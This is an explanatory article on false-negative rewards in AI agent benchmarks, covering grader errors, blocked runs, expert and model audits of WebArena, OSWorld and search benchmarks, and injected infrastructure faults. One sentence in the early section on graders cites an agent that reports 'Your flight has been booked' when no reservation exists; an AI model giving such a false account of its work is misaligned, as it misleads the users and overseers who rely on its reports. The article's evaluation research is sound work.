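# False-negative rewards in agent benchmarks: correct work scored as failure, and how to detect and correct it

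## How an agent run is scored, and when a zero is wrong

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do some kind of work, such as finding facts on the web, operating desktop software or repairing code. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a search engine or a command-line shell. After each attempt, the benchmark records a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent's score is the share of 1s. A false-negative reward is a 0 that does not reflect a failure of the agent. This can happen when the agent finishes the task but the automatic check rejects the result, or when a website outage or a broken search tool prevents an agent that was on course from finishing.

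### From the instruction to the stored reward

WebArena is a benchmark that runs on six self-hosted websites, including a map, an encyclopedia and a shop. One of its tasks is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and its reference answer is "Acadia National Park".

The harness, the code that manages the test, starts a run by launching the environment and passing the instruction to the scaffold, the code around the model. The environment is everything the agent can act on (here the websites, in other benchmarks a virtual machine or the open web). The scaffold converts the current page into text or a screenshot, sends it to the model, extracts an action from the reply and carries it out in the browser. It then repeats the process with the new page. To answer the Maine question, the model has to establish that the largest city is Portland, look for national parks nearby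 and compare distances, which may take several rounds. Once the model has an answer, the scaffold passes it to the harness.

The full record of the run is the trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts re-judge 1,302 runs by web agents, and they define a trajectory as

$$\mathcal{T} = \{o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, \ldots, (r_{n-1}, a_{n-1}), o_n\}$$

where $o_i$ is the state of the browser at step $i$ (a screenshot plus two text versions of the page), $a_i$ is the action and $r_i$ is the model's written reasoning for it. Anyone who later wants to know whether a zero was deserved has to work from this record.

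Finally, the harness calls the grader, meaning whatever turns a finished run into a reward. For the Maine question, the grader compares strings. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that answers in a full sentence, saying that Acadia National Park is the closest to Portland. The grader accepts only "Acadia National Park", so it returns 0, and the harness stores the same score it stores for agents that never found the park.

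Other tasks need different kinds of graders. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent can end a run with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists, so a grader for that task checks the final state of the database. Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the agent's program. When answers are too open-ended for a fixed rule, a second language model (an LLM judge) grades the result.

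Terms vary by source. Anthropic calls the trajectory a "transcript" or "trace" and uses "harness" for both pieces of code, the "evaluation harness" and the "agent harness".

An agent's leaderboard score depends on the harness, the environment, the scaffold and the grader as well as on the model. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), a capable agent may still fail because the task is ambiguous or the harness is broken.

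### Two kinds of wrong zero

The Maine answer is a grader false negative, meaning that the result satisfies the task as stated but the grader scores it as failed. The other kind of wrong zero is a blocked run, in which a fault outside the agent kept it from succeeding. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found blocked runs among 150 that public benchmarks had recorded as failures. On AssistantBench, a set of questions about the live web, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google, though the run might have succeeded on another day. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, one task concerned the battery percentage, but no agent could have completed it because the virtual machine's power-supply folder was empty.

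Grader false negatives and blocked runs need different corrections. A better grader can rescore the old trajectory of a grader false negative and change the 0 to a 1. A blocked run contains no correct result to credit, so the operator has to rerun the task, fix it, or exclude it from the score.

Sources define "false negative" differently. Dong and colleagues give each recorded failure one of four labels: genuine agent failure, evaluator false negative, broken task, or unclear. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also counts zeros from impossible tasks as false negatives.

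*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores every run twice. An outcome label records whether the user got what they asked for, and a process score records how well the agent acted given what the environment allowed. An agent that reaches the right product but then can't log in because it has no password gets a failed outcome and full process credit. Under this scheme the outcome zero is correct, and it misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of skill.

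People also disagree about whether a zero caused by a scaffold bug is wrong. Anthropic counts the scaffold as part of the agent under evaluation, so such a zero correctly records a failure by the agent. But the zero is wrong if the score is meant to rank models.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Setting what the run achieved against what the grader recorded gives four cases:

| | Grader records a pass | Grader records a failure |
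|---|---|---|
| **Result satisfies the task** | True positive | Grader false negative |
| **Result does not satisfy the task** | False positive | True negative (blocked runs land here) |

Blocked runs sit in the bottom right cell because the task was not done and the grader correctly marked it as failed. An audit that checks only whether the grader's verdict was correct will miss all of them, so they need a separate count.

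Two rates have the top right cell as their numerator. The false-negative rate is the share of correct runs that the grader fails, so its denominator is the total of the top row. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write it as $P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$ in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders, where $\tilde r$ is the recorded reward and $r^*$ is the reward the designer intended. The false omission rate is the share of recorded failures that were correct, so its denominator is the total of the right-hand column.

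Real counts show how far apart the two can be. Lù and colleagues report the success rates of four models on WebArena, once by expert judgment and once by the benchmark's own rules. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) adds the precision and recall of those rules against the experts, 79.0% and 53.8%. The percentages fit one set of whole numbers, 310 runs in all. (That is 78 runs for each of three models and 76 for Llama 3.3, which did not complete two of the tasks.)

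| WebArena runs | Recorded pass | Recorded failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge successful | 64 | 55 | 119 |
| Experts judge unsuccessful | 17 | 174 | 191 |
| Total | 81 | 229 | 310 |

The false-negative rate is 55 out of 119, or 46%. The false omission rate is 55 out of 229, or 24%. Both rates count the same 55 runs, and neither includes blocked runs, because the experts judged only whether the agent's actions achieved the goal.

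The second rate also moves when the grader does not. If $s$ is the share of runs that truly succeed and $p$ the share that the grader passes, then

$$\text{false omission rate} = \text{false-negative rate} \times \frac{s}{1 - p}.$$

In these data $s$ is 38%. Suppose a stronger agent truly succeeded on 80% of the tasks, and the grader made each kind of error at the same rate as before. The false omission rate, the share of recorded failures that are wrong, would rise from 24% to about 67%. So a false omission rate from an audit of older, weaker agents is a poor estimate of the rate for a current one.

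The experts' labels are also judgments, and other judges might be stricter. When two of the annotators labelled the same WebArena runs of one model, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the annotators had called successful, drawn from the whole expert-labelled collection, and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. If that proportion held for WebArena, the most favourable case for the grader would be that all such runs were among the 55 it rejected. Its false-negative rate would then fall only to about 26%.

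Published figures often don't make clear which error rate they measure. *TinyV* (2025), a study of rule-based graders for mathematics answers, reports that 87,000 of the 226,000 responses marked incorrect, or 38.5%, were correct. This is a false omission rate, but the paper presents it under the heading of false negatives, so readers could easily think the grader rejects 38.5% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite the same figure, correctly worded, directly after an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based mathematics graders, which corresponds to a false-negative rate of 7 to 14%. The two rates look contradictory only because the first is a share of the responses marked incorrect and the second is a share of the correct responses.

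Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs, sampling only recorded failures, so their audit also yields a false omission rate. That rate is 10.7% for grader errors alone and 15.3% with broken tasks included.

The same grading error can be called a false negative or a false positive, depending on which class is treated as positive. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) studies graders that check a list of criteria, and it treats "unmet" as the positive class. A criterion that the agent met but the grader rejected is therefore a false positive. The paper also calls this error "over-rejection", a plainer name that avoids the ambiguity.

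### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues offer a framework for finding where such errors get in. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, on earlier reports of faults and on the team's own experience of building benchmarks. It rests on two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure.
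- Outcome validity: the evaluation result truly indicates whether the agent did the task.

In the NeurIPS talk slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu writes task validity and outcome validity as equivalences. An agent should succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested, and the grader should return a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded. A wrong zero can come from a failure of either kind of validity. If a capable agent cannot succeed because the site is down or the task is impossible, task validity has failed and the run is a blocked run. If the agent succeeds but the grader returns a zero, outcome validity has failed and the zero is a grader false negative. Failures in the opposite direction, such as shortcuts in the task and graders that accept bad work, produce undeserved passes.

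The checklist turns the conditions into items that a benchmark either meets or fails. For tasks, outside services must be available and their rate limits managed, and the harness should detect any outage and stop the evaluation. GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and WebArena fail both items. Another item is an automatic solver that completes every task, which would prove that they are all possible. For outcomes, a grader that compares strings should accept equivalent expressions and tolerate redundant words, and a grader that compares final states should account for every state that a successful run could leave behind.

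Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Their work focuses more on undeserved passes than on undeserved failures, and five of the six new findings they highlight are overestimates, with only the one on OSWorld an underestimate. Their checklist can also miss false negatives. WebArena passes its checks for equivalent expressions and redundant words, even though redundant words caused the Maine answer to be scored as a failure.

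Some faults fit more than one condition. In the OSWorld case, live websites had changed their layout, and the graders still checked for page elements that no longer existed. The assessment classifies this as a task validity problem because the environment was not frozen. But it is also a grader false negative, since an agent could complete such a task correctly and get a zero from the outdated check.

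### Zeros that are right

Of the 150 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues audited, 122 were real. In 6 of these, the agent called a tool with invalid arguments or ran into the limits of the actions open to it. An invalid call is the agent's own mistake if the tool was working and the agent could have called it properly. In 18 the agent violated the task's specification, and in 8 it stopped too early. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the agent stopped too early. The user asked it to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon figure on the box. The agent found the right cereal and put it in the cart but didn't buy it, so the zero is correct even though the agent had done nearly everything.

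Runs in which the agent gives up are harder to classify. Rosset and colleagues do not lower an agent's process score for encountering a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product, but they do for quitting after a single failed attempt. By that standard, the AssistantBench agent can reasonably be counted as blocked, because it went on to try a second search engine. An agent that stopped at the first error message when it had another option would have failed.

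Format is the other contested case, and whether a zero is correct depends on the wording of the task. Zhu and colleagues count an answer that ignores a stated format as a true failure. Anthropic describes the opposite case in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests assumed a particular path. An agent that saved the script elsewhere still followed the instruction. The Maine question, as Lù and colleagues quote it, doesn't specify a format either, so the full sentence is a correct answer. A zero would be correct if the instruction had asked for only the name of the park.

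## How often recorded failures are wrong in web and desktop benchmarks

Two teams rechecked the recorded scores of web and desktop agent runs. Lù and colleagues had experts judge both passes and failures, and the results imply that 14.3% of the recorded failures were correct runs. Dong and colleagues checked only recorded failures and found that 10.7% were correct. The rates vary widely between benchmarks and also depend on who judges the runs.

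### Expert labels for 1,302 web runs

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to find out how well LLM judges work, and in the process they also checked the benchmarks' own graders. Their agents attempted 351 tasks from WebArena, AssistantBench and three other benchmarks. VisualWebArena requires the agent to interpret images (to buy the television with the widest bezel, for example). WorkArena has 18 basic tasks on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office workflows, and WorkArena++ adds longer tasks that combine several smaller ones. The researchers ran the agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3, but left Llama out of VisualWebArena because it can't process images.

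Six experts who research web agents reviewed the runs in a viewer that showed the screenshots, the actions and the model's reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had caused unwanted side effects and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. When they disagreed, they discussed the run until they agreed on a label.

The team kept 196 runs for development and compared the experts' success labels with the benchmarks' rule-based graders on the other 1,106. The rules had a precision of 83.8%, which is the share of recorded passes that the experts accepted. Their recall, the share of expert-accepted runs that the rules passed, was 55.9%, which makes the false-negative rate 44.1%. The arithmetic that gave the WebArena counts in the previous section works for the other benchmarks too:

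| Benchmark | Runs | Successful (experts) | Passed (rules) | Precision | Recall | Recorded failures that experts judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 55 of 229 (24.0%) |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 54 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 33 of 222 (14.9%) |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 4 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 7 of 104 (6.7%) |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
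| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 32 of 324 (9.9%) |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 197 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 130 of 909 (14.3%) |

The rules failed 130 correct runs and passed 32 incorrect ones, so the agents' success rate was only 17.8% under the rules, compared with 26.7% under the experts' judgments.

AssistantBench has the lowest share of wrong zeros in the table, at 6.7%, even though its grader rejected seven of the eight correct runs. The agents almost never succeeded there, so the seven wrong zeros sit among 97 deserved ones. Someone who audited only the failures would have concluded that the AssistantBench grader was the best of the five. (Eight successes are too few to say much about its true recall, but the same thing happens on WorkArena++, with 52.)

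The size of the error also varied with the model. On WebArena, the experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of the tasks, while the rules gave it credit for 30.8%, a gap of 24 points. For Llama 3.3 the gap was 4 points, 22.4% against 18.4%. Adding the same correction to every model's score would therefore not have fixed both.

All 12 LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested had higher recall than the rules but lower precision, below 70% in every case. A GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page, for instance, had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%. It rejected far fewer correct runs than the rules did, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. These judges are as old as the agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform as a judge.

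### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues used only existing public runs that had a reward of zero and included screenshots, actions and step-by-step reasoning. They drew 25 runs each for WebArena and WorkArena, and 24 each for VisualWebArena and AssistantBench, from the collection of Lù and colleagues. Within each benchmark, they shuffled each agent's runs and picked from the agents in turn so that no one model would dominate. They took another 60 runs from OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of OSWorld meant to improve its tasks and graders, using 20 from each of three agents and spreading them across desktop applications.

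The team used eight of these 158 runs to calibrate the written labelling guide and then excluded them, leaving 93 web runs and 57 desktop runs. All the web runs come from AgentRewardBench, so the audit is a second check on part of the same material, not an independent replication of the earlier result.

Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. They gave each run one of the four verdicts described in the previous section and also labelled the cause of each genuine failure. The models differed on the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs plus 30 on which the models had agreed, 104 in all. Neither group could see the other's labels or the models'. Where the two groups agreed, their label became final; otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the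 models' shared label without a human check.

Under the final labels, 23 of the 150 zeros are wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Of these 23, 16 are grader false negatives (10.7% of all zeros, interval 6.7% to 16.6%). The other 7 are runs that Dong and colleagues call broken tasks and the table below lists as blocked runs (4.7%, interval 2.3% to 9.3%). Another 5 runs (3.3%) stayed unclear because the released record didn't contain enough evidence. The intervals in the table's last column are calculated from the counts with Wilson's method, which the team also used for the totals.

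| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failure | Grader false negative | Blocked run | Unclear | Wrong zeros (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (9.8–29.4%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9%) |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (4.5–32.1%) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% (0–13.8%) |
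| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10.4–22.0%) |

With 23 or 24 runs per web benchmark, the intervals overlap too much to rank the benchmarks from the table. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. Several agents attempted the same tasks, so one faulty grader or impossible task can make every agent's run on a task fail. For example, both blocked runs on OSWorld seem to come from the same task, the one about the battery percentage.

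The benchmarks differ more clearly in their kinds of error than in their error rates. All five wrong zeros on WebArena are answers that the string comparison rejected. For one task about the top ten posts in a books forum, the agent correctly listed the five that recommended a single book. All five on AssistantBench are runs that were blocked because search engines were down or required a CAPTCHA. Before the audit, Lù and colleagues had already switched to DuckDuckGo because the benchmark's usual search page blocked automated browsers, which made the tasks impossible. On OSWorld, even after the revision, the graders failed to recognize eight valid solutions that took a different route.

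WorkArena is the only benchmark where the audit found no wrong zeros. Its grader checks whether specific records and fields in ServiceNow hold the values the task required, so the wording of the agent's reply doesn't affect the score. This avoids the fault that caused WebArena's wrong zeros. The tasks also don't depend on the open web, where the AssistantBench agents got stuck.

But 24 runs is a small sample, and a count of zero still allows for a true rate of up to 13.8%. Lù and colleagues' experts had found 3 successes among the 30 recorded WorkArena failures in their comparison. Either the later sample missed those runs or the later judges disagreed about them. WorkArena++ also uses ServiceNow, yet its rules passed only 38.5% of the runs that the experts accepted, so the platform doesn't guarantee good grading. Longer tasks probably allow more acceptable end states that the rule writers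 didn't foresee.

Most of the genuine failures were clear-cut. In 36 of the 122, the largest group, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". In another 20, the agent kept making new plans without finding one that worked.

### How far the judges agreed

The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the 150 runs and differed on the other 11. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for the verdicts but only 0.41 for the causes of genuine failures. People reviewed 74 runs because the models had differed. In 63 of these, both models judged that the zero was deserved and disagreed only about what the agent had done wrong.

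The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement between a human group and a model was lower, at 76.0% to 81.7%, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.32. Dong and colleagues point out that the 104 runs include every case on which the models differed, so agreement should be higher on an ordinary sample. This can't fully explain the low agreement between people and models, because the models gave the same verdict as each other on 93 of the 104 runs. People and models seem to have applied different standards, so the lack of a human check on the other 46 runs is a weakness of the audit.

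The share of wrong zeros among the 104 runs shows how much this matters:

| Judge | Runs labelled as wrong zeros | Share of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 8 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 13.5% |
| Human group 1 | 21 | 20.2% |
| Human group 2 | 14 | 13.5% |

Different judges using the same runs and the same written guide produced rates from 7.7% to 20.2%, with a mean of 13.7% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. That range is about as wide as the confidence interval around the 15.3%, which accounts only for sampling error and not for differences between judges. Anyone using a single judge for an audit should expect an error of this size on top of the sampling error.

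If the older expert labels are right, a sample with this mix of web benchmarks should contain about 13 grader false negatives, but Dong and colleagues found 8. Chance alone could explain the difference, and so could stricter judging. Rosset and colleagues were stricter than the experts when they rechecked 30 of the experts' successes.

Dong and colleagues then removed the screenshots and had both models judge the runs again. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of grader false negatives detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude, and agreement between the two models fell from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60. A benchmark with on-screen tasks that publishes only text logs will therefore look better in an audit than it should.

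### Applying the rates to other agents and benchmarks

The overall rate of 15.3% depends on the mix of benchmarks. OSWorld makes up 38% of the sample and each of the others about 15%. These weights reflect the sampling quotas, not how widely the benchmarks are used. Other environments can have much lower rates for particular faults. *ProbeAgent* (2026) attributes only 3.1% of 940 failures in automatically checked environments to the harness.

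The false omission rates from Dong and colleagues can't be converted to false-negative rates without further data. For example, if 10.7% of a benchmark's recorded failures are correct runs and all its recorded passes are deserved, an agent with 900 passes and 100 failures had about 11 correct runs scored as failures, or 1% of all its correct runs. If the agent had 100 passes and 900 failures instead, about 96 correct runs were scored as failures, or 49%.

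An audit of failures also can't show whether the benchmark's score is too low overall, because undeserved passes raise the score and this audit didn't check for them. In data from Lù and colleagues, who did check, undeserved failures outnumbered undeserved passes by four to one, but that ratio is specific to the graders and agents they studied.

The agents tested are now old. The four models behind the 93 web runs were current in early 2025, and experts judged about a quarter of their runs successful. With an unchanged grader, a stronger agent would have a higher false omission rate, as in the WebArena calculation in the previous section. But changes to graders and agents since then can also lower the rate. WebArena now has a repaired version called WebArena Verified, and a string comparison is less likely to wrongly fail a model that replies with only the answer. The old rates don't show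 which effect is larger for a given benchmark today, but they do show that wrong zeros were common enough on several widely used benchmarks to be worth checking for.

### Search benchmarks: GAIA and BrowseComp

Much less is known about wrongly failed runs on the main benchmarks used to compare search agents. The best known are GAIA and BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Audits of the two have concentrated on faulty questions and reference answers. *Bathys* (2026) lists eight BrowseComp entries with misspelled, variant or non-unique reference answers. *FineVerify* (2026) reports ten faulty cases, confirmed by people, in 200 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version that replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. Users of Hugging Face, which hosts GAIA's data, have opened at least four threads about reference answers they believe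 are wrong.

These counts don't give the rate of wrongly recorded failures. A wrong reference answer causes such a failure only if the agent finds the right answer. Checking the questions alone also misses correct answers that the grader rejected for their wording and runs that ended because a page was down.

Other studies examine runs but accept the grader's scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) sorts every attempt into correct, wrong and several kinds of technical error, such as a prompt that exceeded the provider's limit or a blocked request. This separates some blocked runs from wrong answers, but "wrong" still means whatever GAIA's own scorer marked as wrong. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) finds errors in 72% of steps on GAIA and 25% on BrowseComp, but an agent can recover from bad steps and still reach a correct answer.

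*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) addresses blocked runs more directly. Its team used a language model to search 1,634 logs from AssistantBench and two scientific programming benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a CAPTCHA. The share of runs that were actually blocked must be lower, because many agents get past such obstacles or would have failed anyway. The team also ran agents on GAIA but left those logs out of the analysis.

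The closest thing to an audit of failed BrowseComp runs is a by-product of *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). To collect genuine failures and mark the decisive mistake in each, the researchers had to discard recorded failures that were not genuine. They ran eight open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and three other search benchmarks: DeepSearchQA, Seal-0 and xBench-DeepSearch. Of 3,500 runs, 3,288 ended with a gradable answer, and an LLM judge marked 1,674 of these incorrect.

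Four annotators then went through the 1,674 failures, each taking a separate part, and kept 1,243. They discarded a run for any of these reasons:

- The answer was acceptable and differed from the reference answer only in an alias, a unit, rounding or format.
- The question was ambiguous or had several defensible answers, or its reference answer was out of date.
- The recording was damaged or incomplete.
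- The environment was at fault, for example because the search tool returned nothing throughout the run.
- The agent had made several equally serious mistakes, so that no single one could count as decisive.

The 431 discarded runs are 25.7% of the recorded failures. The share that annotators noticed had been wrongly scored zero is smaller, because runs were also discarded for damaged recordings and multiple mistakes, which don't make a zero wrong. Liang and colleagues don't give a count for each reason, so the exact share is unknown.

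They may also have missed some. The guidelines told them to work from the recorded run without browsing the web, which makes it hard to discover a wrong reference answer unless the agent happened to find the evidence. They also never saw the 212 runs without a gradable answer. Some of those runs had hit a length or turn limit, but others had stopped because of a tool error the agent couldn't recover from, and a benchmark would normally record a zero for those too.

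## Failures of tools, websites and machines

A fault outside the agent can cause a score of zero in two ways. It can block the agent from information or an action the task requires, so the agent answers wrongly or gives up. It can also end the run before there is anything to grade, in which case the harness records a zero by default.

### What each fault looks like in the trajectory

A search service rejects requests above its rate limit, usually with the error code 429. An evaluation that runs many agents in parallel on one account can reach this limit even if each agent searches at a normal pace. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with faults, classifies an ordinary rate limit as recoverable and an account suspension as permanent. Both produce error messages in the tool output, but after a suspension every later search fails.

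Some faults produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud faults, which return an explicit error, from quiet ones, in which the tool returns a well-formed but wrong value. The test services in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) have only quiet faults. They always report success, but an orders service, for example, may treat "and" in a query as "or". In the trajectory, the agent then appears to have reasoned badly, and someone can find the fault only by repeating the query against a working service.

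A website that suspects a bot shows a CAPTCHA or refuses access. The run then contains a screenshot of the challenge, often followed by reloads or a switch to another site, as in the AssistantBench runs that Dong and colleagues found. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the errors in runs by four web agents. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, 2.4% to 3.0% of the runs with errors included a block by a page failure, CAPTCHA or login wall. The share was 3.5% to 4.6% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites, and 7.8% to 12.2% on WebTailBench. These aren't shares of wrong zeros, because a run can contain several errors and the block may not have been the decisive one.

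A dead link returns a "not found" error, which is easy to spot, but a changed page may cause no error, and the agent scrolls and clicks in search of a menu that the site has removed. Tasks with fixed dates can also expire. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 75 such tasks in WebVoyager, many with dates now in the past, so an agent can no longer find a hotel room for those nights. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 43% of those 28, a software package, online service or web page had changed after the benchmark's release. When several agents fail at the same step of the same task, a change of this kind is a likely cause.

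A run that exceeds its time limit stops before the agent gives a final answer. Reviewers can't tell from the record whether the agent worked slowly or spent the time waiting for a tool or the model's provider, unless the harness timestamps each request and reply.

If a program exceeds the memory limit, the system may kill the whole container, the isolated environment in which the task runs. The trajectory then breaks off in the middle of a command. The reason appears only in the machine or cluster log, and is lost unless the harness saves that log with the run.

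Missing hardware and credentials cause permission errors, login pages or empty readings, as in OSWorld's battery task, and these failures recur in every run. In the fault-injection test of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a timeout clears on half of all retries, but a permission error never clears. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes similar cases in which agents planned the right steps but their tools could not read an audio or video file.

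An error message alone is weak evidence that a run was blocked. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on SciCode and CORE-Bench, even agents that solved the task almost always had a failed tool call. The label "tool failure" can also mislead. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports it in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs, but there the term covers the agents' own missing or misdirected entries in calendars, notes and email.

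### Injected network and server faults

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measured the effect of such faults by adding them to working benchmarks. It uses a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the websites. The proxy decrypts each request, forwards it to the site, and then either passes on the reply or replaces it. The user chooses which pages fail and how often, without changing the agent or the benchmark.

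The proxy simulates a network error by waiting ten seconds and then showing an error page, and a server error by returning the code 500. Kara and colleagues expected a capable agent to reload the page in both cases, as a person would. They tested three GPT-4o agents on 660 WebArena tasks, all of WebVoyager, and the 112 tasks of REAL, which uses replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber. They then repeated the faulted runs with an added instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

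| Benchmark | Condition | Success rate | Steps per task | Success rate with reload instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | No fault | 12.4% | 12.6 | – |
| | Network error | 3.7% | 3.2 | 7.1% |
| | Server error | 5.3% | 3.0 | 9.0% |
| REAL | No fault | 17.0% | 18.6 | – |
| | Network error | 4.5% | 6.3 | 3.6% |
| | Server error | 7.1% | 12.8 | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | No fault | 42% | 17.1 | – |
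| | Network error | 2% | 24.4 | 41% |
| | Server error | 30% | 19.4 | 41% |

Network errors cost the agents between 70% and 95% of their clean score. The WebVoyager agent did much better with server errors because its scaffold sends it to Google when a page fails, which is no help if the whole connection seems to be down. One added instruction restored nearly all of its score under both faults. Many of these zeros were therefore avoidable, and it would be wrong to class them all as blocked runs. (On REAL, the apparent drop from 4.5% to 3.6% is a single task.)

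A monitor for infrastructure failures should flag unusually long runs as well as unusually short ones. Kara and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in steps and cost can alert developers to such a failure. That works for WebArena, where the agent soon declared tasks infeasible and the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about 3. But on WebVoyager the network error made runs longer.

The experimenters chose how often the faults occurred, so the drops measure how sensitive the agents were, not how much ordinary outages lower published scores. GPT-4o is also an old model, but somewhat newer ones were fragile too. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) injected mostly permanent faults into the tools of agents built on two open-weight models. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger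 a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter one. Neither experiment shows how well the strongest current models recover.

### Different rules for the same live websites

On live websites, the operator can't control which faults occur but can decide how to score them. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven published WebVoyager results. CAPTCHAs and rate limits counted as failures in three of them, and the researchers could not establish the rule for the other eight. Only three of the eleven were published with the country where the agent ran, although location changes what a site displays. ESPN, for instance, shows or hides whole sports depending on where the visitor is, and European visitors have to deal with cookie banners.

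Six of the eleven results left out some tasks, and for three of these the number left out is unknown. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as "impossible" when testing their web agent, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The agent's reported score on the remaining 588 is 89%. If it had failed all 55, it would have scored about 81% on the full set, so the exclusions alone could account for up to eight points. Skyvern's developers removed only eight tasks when testing their own agent, but made others easier. In one, they lowered the minimum recipe rating from five stars to 4.5.

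Updating expired dates changes a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach the new date. Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, sets dates relative to the day of the run, such as 20 days ahead. It also names the website for each task and recommends using a US IP address.

On the revised version of WebVoyager, OpenAI's agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. The 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of outages or CAPTCHAs alone, because the revision also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted an answer found on the wrong website as a failure.

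### Memory, processor and time limits

Coding benchmarks usually depend less on live websites and more on the machine that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster had treated that amount as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The benchmark's official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system.

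The team repeated the evaluation under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% under the strict limit, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate didn't change significantly between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40). Most agents whose containers crashed had not been on track to reach a correct solution, so counting every crash as a false negative would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

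Above three times the recommended resources, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. In this range, the extra memory made new solutions possible. On a task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models install large Python libraries and run out of memory before writing any code, while others program the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. In total, removing the cap raised the score by 6 points over the strict setting.

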